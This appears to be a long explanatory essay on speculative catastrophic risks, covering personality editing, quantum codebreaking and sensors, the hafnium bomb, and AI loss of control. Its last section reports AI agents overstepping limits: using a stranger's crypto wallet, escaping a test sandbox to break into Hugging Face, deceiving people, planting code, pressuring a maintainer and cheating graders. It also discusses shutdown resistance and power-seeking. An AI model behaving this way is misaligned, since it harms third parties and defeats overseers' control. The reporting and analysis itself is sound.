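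If researchers knew the exact effect of every common genetic variant, those variants would account for 4.8% of the variation in measured agreeableness and 9.3% in extraversion, with the other traits in between. Much of the gap between these figures and the twin estimates probably comes from rare variants, interactions between genes, and errors in measuring personality. The scores that researchers can calculate from a person's DNA today predict even less, from 1.0% of the variation in agreeableness to 3.6% in extraversion.

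Juan Ordoñana, a psychobiologist at the University of Murcia, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified* that the predictive power of such scores is "very limited" and has little practical relevance. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of *Nature*'s referees also asked the authors to stress throughout that the effects were small. Another had expected the new neuroticism score to do much better than an existing one, which was built from less than half as much data and predicted 3.31% of the variation in one group.

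Genetic personality editing is getting nearer, but unevenly. The previous large study, *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, found 234 associated regions in 2024. The count has risen more than fivefold in two years, but prediction has improved much less.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have embryos tested and choose one by its genetic score. This changes nobody's DNA, but it is the only way in which anyone could use personality scores on a child today. The expected gain in a trait, measured in standard deviations, is about:

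gain = i(n) × √(R²/2)

R² is the share of the trait's variation that the score predicts. We halve it because siblings share much of their DNA, so only about half of the variation in scores occurs within a family. The square root turns this variance into a standard deviation. The number i(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations.

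With 10 embryos, i is 1.54. If the score predicts 2% of the variation, the square root of R²/2 is 0.1 and the gain is about 0.15 standard deviations. An otherwise average child would be expected to reach about the 56th percentile. The 3.6% figure for extraversion gives a gain of 0.21 standard deviations, or about the 58th percentile. Even a perfect score for common variants, which would predict 9.3% of the variation, would give a gain of only 0.33 standard deviations.

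More embryos don't help much. With 100 embryos, i rises only to about 2.5, so ten times as many embryos give less than twice the gain. To gain one standard deviation from the 2% score, i would have to reach 10, but a trillion embryos would raise it only to about 7. The formula also overstates the gain, since it assumes that every embryo could become a healthy baby. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a similar derivation and also concludes that choosing embryos for such traits has limited use.

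Selecting embryos for one trait can also affect others. For example, Progress Educational Trust says that parents who pick an embryo with a lower genetic risk of schizophrenia may unknowingly pick one with a lower genetic score for years of education.

### Editing many genes at once

If doctors could edit an embryo's DNA, a couple would not be limited to choosing among the embryos they have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited, targeting a single gene to try to make them immune to HIV. He went to prison for it. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, ask what would happen if doctors could safely edit many variants at once, which the researchers think might become technically possible in about 30 years.

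Visscher and colleagues took variants already associated with several diseases, assumed that the variants cause them, and calculated the effect of editing up to ten for each disease. In people with edited genomes, the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease would fall from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Major depression would fall only from 15% to 9%. The modeled drop for coronary disease is so large because some rare variants protect strongly against it, and most people lack them. The paper mentions personality as a possible target but doesn't model it. Of the diseases it covers, depression is probably the best guide to personality, since it overlaps with neuroticism, and it had the smallest proportional drop in risk.

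A typical variant on the extraversion list shifts the trait by 0.009 standard deviations per copy. If each edit added one favourable copy on average, a change of one standard deviation would take roughly 110 edits. Visscher and colleagues expect tens or hundreds of edits to become possible within a generation. But the calculation assumes that each variant on the list causes the difference, when many probably just sit near the one that does. In the model for coronary disease, misidentifying the two most important of ten variants cuts the reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than 10-fold. Editing can also damage DNA in the wrong place, and a variant that helps with one trait may do harm elsewhere.

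A group of scientists replied in *Nature*, in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. Campaigners responding in Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, under the heading "Eugenics in Nature", pointed out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing. Visscher and colleagues had themselves called it speculative and listed most of the technical problems. The critics' safety warning seems right for now, but it doesn't refute a forecast about what could be possible in 30 years.

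Most progress so far has been in editing patients, not embryos. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit designed for him alone. They then negotiated for months with American regulators over a simpler route to trials, and planned to treat at least five more patients, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Personalized gene editing helped one baby*. Their method changes single letters of DNA, and the patient's children would not inherit the changes. The same year, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing disease. International gene therapy societies responded to the growing interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. American law already stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it.

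### A regime that never ends

A failed therapy would harm the people who received it, and a harmful edit might pass to their children, but neither comes close to an existential catastrophe. The worst case people have described is a government that uses such tools to make its rule permanent. This would count as existential even if nobody died, because humanity could lose the ability to choose any other future.

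In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. A regime that wanted to last would therefore have to stop later leaders from relaxing its grip. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Caplan suggests that it might use genetic testing for this, since political orientation is partly heritable. It could keep people with the wrong predispositions out of power, or even breed a loyal population.

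Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork. It also covers every route to such a government, including propaganda and surveillance, so the probability of one that depends on personality editing must be lower. He added that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophes could bring about a totalitarian one.

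The genetic version faces several obstacles. Nobody has identified a trait that makes people loyal to whoever is in charge. Agreeableness, perhaps the closest of the Big Five traits, is the one that DNA predicts worst, and its genetic associations vary most between groups of people. Even if a loyalty trait existed, much of its variation would probably come from people's environments rather than their genes. A dictator would also have to keep power by ordinary means for decades while the edited children grew up.

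Scale is another difficulty. Visscher and colleagues note that if 1% of a population had an edit that moved some trait by five standard deviations, the population's average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. To change a whole society, a regime would need most babies to come from IVF.

Caplan's plan of screening future leaders avoids this, because the regime needs to check only a few thousand people. It is the most plausible version, but it works badly with current science. Suppose the regime wants to exclude the least loyal tenth of candidates, and has a genetic score that predicts loyalty as well as the best existing score predicts extraversion. If it rejected the tenth with the worst scores, it would catch only about 17% of the least loyal, compared with 10% if it picked names at random. Watching how candidates behave for a few years, which dictators have always been able to do,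 would surely work better.

A government could try the faster method of using drugs or implants on adults, but it would need a drug that produces lasting obedience in healthy people, and loyal staff to administer it. Using brain technology for surveillance looks nearer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends an interview about devices that are already helping to convict criminals and manipulate workers. Such devices might help a regime find its opponents without changing anyone's mind. So personality editing could in principle contribute to an existential catastrophe, but for now it would add little to the tools that dictators already have.

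### Could better people make the world safer?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed almost the opposite, most fully in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. (Savulescu also co-wrote the paper on polygenic editing.) They argue that human morality evolved for life in small groups, so we care about people close to us and the near future, and much less about strangers or later generations. This was tolerable when one person could kill only a few others, but modern weapons could let a small group kill millions, and richer societies can damage the planet's climate. Doing great harm is also generally easier than doing an equal amount of good. They conclude that we should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education, because this might reduce the risk of catastrophe.

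The bioethicist John Harris made the best-known objection, that such treatment would take away our freedom to do wrong, and with it much of the value of doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are kind by nature find some acts unthinkable, yet we don't call them unfree. This reply seems good if the treatment gives people better motives and leaves them to decide how to act, but less convincing if the treatment makes certain choices impossible.

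Persson and Savulescu's own premise creates a more practical difficulty. If a handful of people can cause a catastrophe, moral enhancement has to reach almost everyone. A programme that covered 99% of the world would leave out about 80 million people, and those who refused might include the most dangerous. Persson and Savulescu have accepted that a safe and effective treatment might have to be compulsory. But any authority able to impose it on the whole world would have the power that Caplan fears, and would need to be trustworthy before the programme began. Voluntary enhancement could still do some good, such as among people who work with dangerous viruses, if a working treatment were found.

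### What can be done now

It is easy to think of useful research on personality editing, and much of it would be worth doing even if no regime ever tried to edit its citizens' personalities. Researchers could measure personality before and after every deep brain stimulation trial, ask relatives as well as patients, and follow people for years. Drug trials could include healthy volunteers and a placebo. These steps would help patients decide on treatment and show early whether anyone was gaining real control over character.

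Governments have also started making rules. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Many countries, but not all, ban heritable editing, and Visscher and colleagues warn that governments might feel pressure to permit editing of traits unrelated to disease if they fear falling behind countries that allow it. They suggest modelling any future use on clinical genetics, where treatment is voluntary and counsellors don't steer the patient's choice.

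Such rules would restrain a democracy more than a dictatorship. But a state that wanted to edit a whole generation would need enough fertility clinics to handle most of its births, and other governments would have many years to notice.

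## What would a quantum weapon be, and could one threaten civilisation?

People roughly agree on what personality editing would be, but "quantum weapon" has several meanings. It can mean military equipment with better sensors and clocks, a computer that breaks codes, or a bomb that releases energy from atoms in some new way. All of these rely on quantum physics, the theory of how matter and light behave at very small scales. Nuclear weapons do too, so in a loose sense the world has had quantum weapons since 1945, and those could plausibly wreck civilisation. It is much less clear that anything newer could do so, or could make nuclear war more likely.

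### Better sensors, clocks and radios

Lasers and transistors depend on the collective behaviour of huge numbers of particles, while newer quantum devices control single atoms, electrons or particles of light. Krelina (2021), in *Quantum Technology for Military Applications*, surveyed how armed forces might use these newer devices. He defined "quantum warfare" broadly enough to cover any military use, but wrote that the technology does not bring "fundamentally new weapons or standalone military systems". It mostly makes existing equipment more precise or efficient, but also adds a few new abilities, such as codebreaking. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a primer published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also expects no new classes of weapons. Because Krelina wrote both reports, the второй isn't independent confirmation of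 the first, but his examples support his conclusion.

Navigation is among the most advanced military uses of quantum technology. Aircraft and missiles often find their position by satellite, but an enemy can jam the signals. Jamming reportedly affected over 40,000 flights in Eastern Europe in six months. Without satellites, a vehicle has to work out its position by adding up its own movements, and small errors accumulate. Quantum sensors can measure those movements more precisely. They cool atoms almost to absolute zero and use lasers to produce an interference pattern that shifts as the vehicle accelerates or turns. Britain tested the idea in flight in 2024, but nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete quantum navigation system when Krelina wrote the primer. Even a complete system would only help a missile reach its target, without changing its warhead.

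Other devices have disappointed or are purely defensive. Experiments suggest that quantum radar, which enthusiasts hoped would reveal stealth aircraft, is largely impractical at radio frequencies. China has built a network of about 12,000 kilometres that protects messages by using quantum physics to share encryption keys and expose eavesdroppers.

### Finding submarines

A sensor that could find submarines would be more worrying because, although harmless by itself, it could make nuclear war more likely. Some nuclear powers keep part of their arsenal on submarines so that they could retaliate even if an attack destroyed everything on land. A country that could locate all of its rival's submarines might be tempted to strike first. The rival, knowing this, might want to fire before it lost them.

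A submarine slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. According to Krelina, conventional magnetic sensors can detect this from several hundred metres away and superconducting ones from a few kilometres. In theoretical models, quantum sensors have a range of up to about 10 kilometres in ideal conditions. A circle with that radius covers 314 square kilometres, and the oceans cover about 360 million, so watching all of them at once would take more than a million sensors even in ideal conditions. A navy would need far fewer to watch only certain straits and coasts, and China has indicated plans for arrays in the South China Sea. Satellites could cover more water, but Krelina thinks quantum sensors in orbit won't have the sensitivity or resolution to find submarines.

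Submarines can also use decoys, and quantum navigation may help them hide by letting them surface less often to correct their position. The danger has a known mechanism and the sensors are improving, but submarines will not soon become easy to find. If a government wrongly believed that its submarines could be found, it might prepare to launch its missiles sooner, so the mistake might be almost as dangerous as a real ability to find them. Krelina asks for technical studies of specific military uses, partly to prevent this kind of mistake, and notes a lack of institutions that do such work. A modest number of physicists and naval analysts could probably fill much of the gap. Of the new quantum technologies, submarine detection comes closest to an existential risk, though only because nuclear weapons already exist.

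### How a quantum computer would break codes

A 2014 article in *China National Defence News*, which Krelina quotes, called quantum computing "no less significant than nuclear weapons" and compared an army without a quantum computer to a blind man fighting someone who can see. Codebreaking is the best reason to take these claims seriously.

Public-key encryption lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. In RSA, a common version, the recipient multiplies two enormous prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can use N to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes. No ordinary computer can recover the primes from an N of 2,048 binary digits (about 617 decimal digits), but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do so efficiently.

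Shor's algorithm turns the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern, as *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out formally. Suppose N is 21. Pick a smaller number, such as 2, and divide each of its powers by 21, keeping only the remainders. They run 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has a period of 6. This means that 2^6 − 1 is a multiple of 21, and it splits neatly in two:

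2^6 − 1 = (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1) = 7 × 9

One prime is 7, and the other is 3, the largest number that divides both 9 and 21. Some starting numbers don't work, and then one tries another.

With a 617-digit N, the period is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, so it can work on a mixture of all the powers. Reading out the remainders would give only one of them, at random, which doesn't reveal the period. Shor's algorithm makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that most answers unrelated to the period cancel out. An ordinary computer can then use the result to find the primes.

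### The shrinking machine

Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA with an N of 2,048 binary digits would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced this to under a million, although the job would take up to a week rather than eight hours. Both papers assumed the same hardware, with one error per 1,000 operations, so the saving came entirely from better methods. These included doing parts of the arithmetic approximately and packing idle logical qubits more tightly, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352.

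Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic, uses shorter keys and is easier for a quantum computer to break. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break it in minutes. The team, mostly from Google, withheld its design to avoid helping attackers, but published a mathematical proof that the design existed. This secrecy gained little time, because by June an independent group had openly published a design needing similar computing resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

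Other hardware might need fewer qubits still. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA in versions that do many operations in parallel. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which uses a special kind of superconducting qubit, estimates 22,593, or about 45,000 on less favourable assumptions. Both papers describe different machines from Gidney's, and these may be harder to build, so the estimates don't directly continue his series. Gidney saw no way to cut his own figure tenfold without changing his hardware assumptions.

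No publicly known quantum computer is close to breaking most public-key encryption. Superconducting computers had hundreds of reliable qubits when Krelina wrote in 2025. But forecasts now put the threat sooner. His 2021 survey cited experts who expected a threat to most public-key encryption in about two decades, while the 2025 primer gives 8–15 years. Readers can use published numbers to track whether this danger is getting nearer, which they can't do for alien contact.

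### Mosca's inequality

An eavesdropper doesn't need a quantum computer to start work. They can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a machine can read them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the consequence in a simple inequality. There is a problem if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine arrives. The last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If the machine arrives before then, someone can read it too soon.

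Krelina's range makes z roughly 7 to 14 years, counting from the end of 2026. The American government wants to replace the encryption on its most important systems by the end of 2030, which makes y about 4. For a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years, x + y is 29, so the work should have begun 15 years ago even if the machine takes 14 years to arrive. For a business plan that matters for five years, the total is 9, which is too long only if the machine arrives early. A message that matters for one year is safe either way.

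Systems that take longer to migrate are at greater risk. If migration takes until 2035, y is about 9, and a quantum computer that arrived in 7 years could break into systems still in use. Digital signatures, which prove who sent something, are often easier to protect in time. Many need to resist forgery only while people rely on them, so x can be close to zero.

The inequality is a good guide to which data to protect first, but using it requires a value for z, which nobody knows. It also doesn't account for how much harm a leak would do. A 25-year-old diplomatic cable, for example, may be embarrassing but not dangerous.

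### Replacing the locks

Governments have begun the replacement anyway. The new methods, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first three standards in 2024, and post-quantum methods already protect some internet traffic.

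On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. The order, reprinted in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026), cites the risk that adversaries are collecting data now to decrypt later. Federal agencies must protect the exchange of keys on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that a memo from the budget office gave agencies 120 days to write plans and set 2035 for full migration. Dille (2026), in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, describes the roadmap NIST issued in October for putting the standards into use. Coker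 (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, says it should help agencies decide which sensitive systems to move first. The European Union wants its critical infrastructure to finish by 2030.

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that a 2031 deadline was "too late. Way too late." She is probably right about secrets that must be kept for a long time, but an earlier deadline would protect only messages that haven't been sent yet, not those that someone has already copied.

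The change has drawbacks besides the labour of finding and updating old systems. Babbush and colleagues note that post-quantum methods use substantially more resources than elliptic curves, which is especially awkward for cryptocurrencies. The replacements could also fail. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that two Belgian researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in 62 minutes, long before any large quantum computer existed. A sensible precaution is to build systems so that engineers can swap one method for another without rewriting everything.

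If the machine arrived before the migration was complete, its owner could read rivals' private communications, forge the signatures on software updates, and steal from cryptocurrency accounts. As many as 2.3 million bitcoins sit in vulnerable accounts that seem to be dormant, so their owners may never move them to safety. But armies usually encrypt most of their secret traffic with a different method, which longer keys would adequately protect. People could also replace broken encryption afterwards, at great expense. Codebreaking is therefore a serious danger but not an existential one, unless it set off a nuclear war, for example by letting someone forge military orders.

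It is still a reason to doubt that a danger can be ignored until the technology exists. Nobody has built the machine or can prove that anyone will, but governments are preparing because they know how it would work, the estimates are falling, and the remedy takes years to install.

### The hafnium bomb

The nucleus of an atom can sometimes hold extra energy for a long time, in a state called an isomer. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years. A gram of the pure isomer would store about 1,330 megajoules, roughly the energy of 300 kilograms of TNT. If someone could make it release its energy all at once, as gamma rays, a grenade-sized bomb could destroy a large building.

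In 1997 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, concluded that the idea was impossible. The following year a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas fired X-rays at a hafnium sample and reported that it gave off gamma rays faster than usual. The effect was small compared with the background noise. In work published in 2001 and 2003, other physicists looked for it with X-rays from particle accelerators and found nothing. Supporters of Collins objected that those beams contained a wide range of energies, and his team published further positive results using more precisely tuned beams.

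The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, still started a hafnium programme in about 2003. It paid for a study of whether anyone could produce enough of the isomer, and then for a separate team to test the effect again. Supporters say the test succeeded, but DARPA restricted the report to official use, so outside scientists couldn't check it properly. In a 2008 review, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called the Collins experiments "statistically marginal and inconsistent". It said that no independent group had confirmed any of the positive results, and judged the isomer impractical for storing energy.

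Even if the effect had been real, it would not have been enough for a bomb. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, so the reaction spreads by itself. The gamma rays from a hafnium nucleus have almost no chance of setting off other nuclei, and electrons would absorb most of the X-rays sent in from outside. Nobody has made a sample in which more than 0.1% of the hafnium was the isomer.

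A hafnium weapon would also be extremely expensive. Pereira and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the electricity alone would cost about a dollar for each joule stored, or $1.3 billion per gram. Matching the Hiroshima bomb's yield of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT would take roughly 50 kilograms and more than $60 trillion. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 100 times as much energy as a nucleus of the isomer could, so a country seeking mass destruction would do far better with weapons it can already build. A cheap hafnium grenade might have blurred the line between conventional and nuclear war, but it would not have been an existential danger by itself.

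The affair partly supports critics such as Omaar, who doubt that a danger deserves attention just because distinguished people take it seriously. The hafnium weapon had credentialed scientists, published papers and Pentagon money behind it, but nobody had demonstrated a way to make it work. Still, the early sceptics were right to test the claim rather than laugh at it. A few careful experiments cost far less than a weapons programme, and if they had found the effect, everyone would have needed to know.

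## What is known about AI catastrophe, and what is still conjecture?

Physicists could settle the dispute about hafnium by looking for the effect, and they didn't find it. AI is harder to dismiss because it plainly works. The doubts are about what it might become and whether people would lose control of it. Observations now support some of the steps towards such a catastrophe, while others rest almost entirely on argument.

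### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the best-known versions of the case for AI catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six premises, which cover the years to 2070, before arguing that the usual support for it is too weak. Leaving out some detail, the case goes like this:

1. Companies build AI systems that are more capable than people, because there are strong incentives to do so.
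2. Some of these systems have aims that differ from ours, because it is hard to give a machine exactly the aims we want.
3. These systems seek power over people, because power helps with almost any aim.
4. People fail to correct them in time and lose control for good.

The result could be extinction, or a future in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important. Thorstad mentions philosophers who argue that even extinction would not be a catastrophe, for example because whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. Such arguments are unlikely to reassure many people.

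### How capable are the systems?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can do. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to people and to AI systems, and records how long the people take. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best systems doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, if the best system today could complete half of the tasks that take a person one working day, the best system in a year could complete half of those that take eight working days, and in two years half of those that take about three months.

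The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

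Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth less impressive. It doesn't explain away the recent growth, because the best systems had passed that range by 2025, and for longer tasks, human time is a fairly steady guide to difficulty.

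A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers improve AI partly by rewarding it for success, which works well in coding and mathematics but badly where success is hard to define or slow to appear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

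The most striking result in a field where results can be checked came on the same day, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and that two organisations behind Lean certified it the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge chose the overall approach, but Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered.

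AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some intellectual work, but no one has shown a system that does so at nearly all of it. The weakness seems to be judgement, which a machine would need to outmanoeuvre people.

### AI that helps to build AI

The weakness might not last long if AI speeds up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a cycle in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. People call the extreme version an intelligence explosion.

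Whether the cycle keeps speeding up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation also needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, it takes 0.8 times as long to develop. The gaps between generations shrink from 12 months to 9.6 and then 7.7, and an endless series of generations would fit into five years, though some physical limit would surely prevent this. But if each generation needs twice as much research as the last, the gaps grow from 12 months to 16 and then 21, so progress slows even though AI helps more and more.

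The best evidence on this comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the test scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If these estimates are right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI accounts for somewhat over a third of its current progress.

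METR gave several reasons for caution. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other developers, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust.

Anthropic's researchers still run the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if the estimate were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't help with the rest, all the work together would take about half as long. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast as without AI. Further gains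 would have to come from the remaining 45%, which might well include choosing research directions, where judgement matters most.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more alarmed. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts us less than a year from AI that improves itself without people, though he accepts the estimates could be wrong. He concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and other researchers can't test those.

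In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues the opposite, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. It also fell further behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than tests. Both findings could be true, since Anthropic's scores measure tests and OpenAI's figures measure work. But an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up real work, so Naam's evidence deserves more weight here than another record test score.

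A single year of faster progress would fit both the runaway case and the one in which the gaps grow. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

### When an AI system breaks the rules

Russell has long argued that the usual way of building AI is the problem. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he points out that people give a machine a fixed objective but can't specify everything they care about. A powerful machine may then achieve the objective at the expense of whatever they left out. In an example from his book *Human Compatible*, a superintelligent machine that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials.

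Small versions of this have happened. Thorstad describes a system that was rewarded for seeing fewer tomato plants in need of water and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems with this much understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally.

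That is a good reply to the cancer story, but the events of 2026 suggest that a system can recognise an ethical objection and carry on. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that found someone's cryptocurrency wallet in June and used it to buy something it needed for a task. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission and concluded that it could go ahead because the wallet's details were public and somebody would probably steal the money anyway. Another agent repeatedly raised ethical questions while downloading data that a government website had refused to give it.

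The largest case came in July. About 700 OpenAI agents that should have been confined to a cybersecurity test worked together, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. No one had told them to. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations its agents may have affected. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into real organisations during tests, but they blamed faulty test set-ups that left the models connected to the internet.

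*AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports similar behaviour by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which used deception and tried to plant malicious code. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved.

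The Associated Press reports, in general terms, that critics see many of these events as security lapses by the companies. That seems right about how the agents got out, especially at the three companies with faulty tests, but it doesn't explain why an agent carried on after meeting a clear prohibition. Yoshua Bengio has suggested that one reason is that the programs that score agents in training can't always detect cheating. An agent that cheats successfully is rewarded, and training then makes it more likely to cheat again. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits one of OpenAI's cases, in which the AI model that checked the answers didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access.

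The incidents don't show how often agents behave like this. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, but most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to reach a real organisation. The incidents also don't show that AI systems have a lasting wish to rule people. Nearly all the agents seem to have been trying to complete a task or get a good score. One kept working on a way round its internet ban after the task had ended, which is stranger but still far from a plan to take over the world.

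### Does it follow that AI would seek power?

Grba sees no reason to think that software built to pursue a given goal could come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. This misses the main argument, in which power is only a means. Russell argues that a machine could resist being switched off without valuing its own survival, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. The agent with the cryptocurrency wallet did something similar on a very small scale when it took money it needed for its task.

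Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the idea a mathematical basis in 2021. In a simplified example, a machine can either shut down or stay on, and it can reach outcome A or B only if it stays on. Shutdown, A and B can be ranked in six orders of preference. Shutdown comes first in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, shutdown would come first in only 1 order in 100. Turner's theorem covers much more complicated situations, but it similarly implies that for most possible sets of preferences, it is better to keep one's options open, which a machine can do only if it stays on.

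Thorstad has three main objections. The first is that we can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe depends on machines wanting power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and the theorem doesn't establish how much power a machine would want.

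His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the machine counts sheep in various ways and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by Turner's method of counting, most machines would choose to enter it. One could reply that a clever machine would treat sheep-counting as much the same as being off, but then we can predict little about what a machine will do from the number of options, and the theorem is no longer a strong argument.

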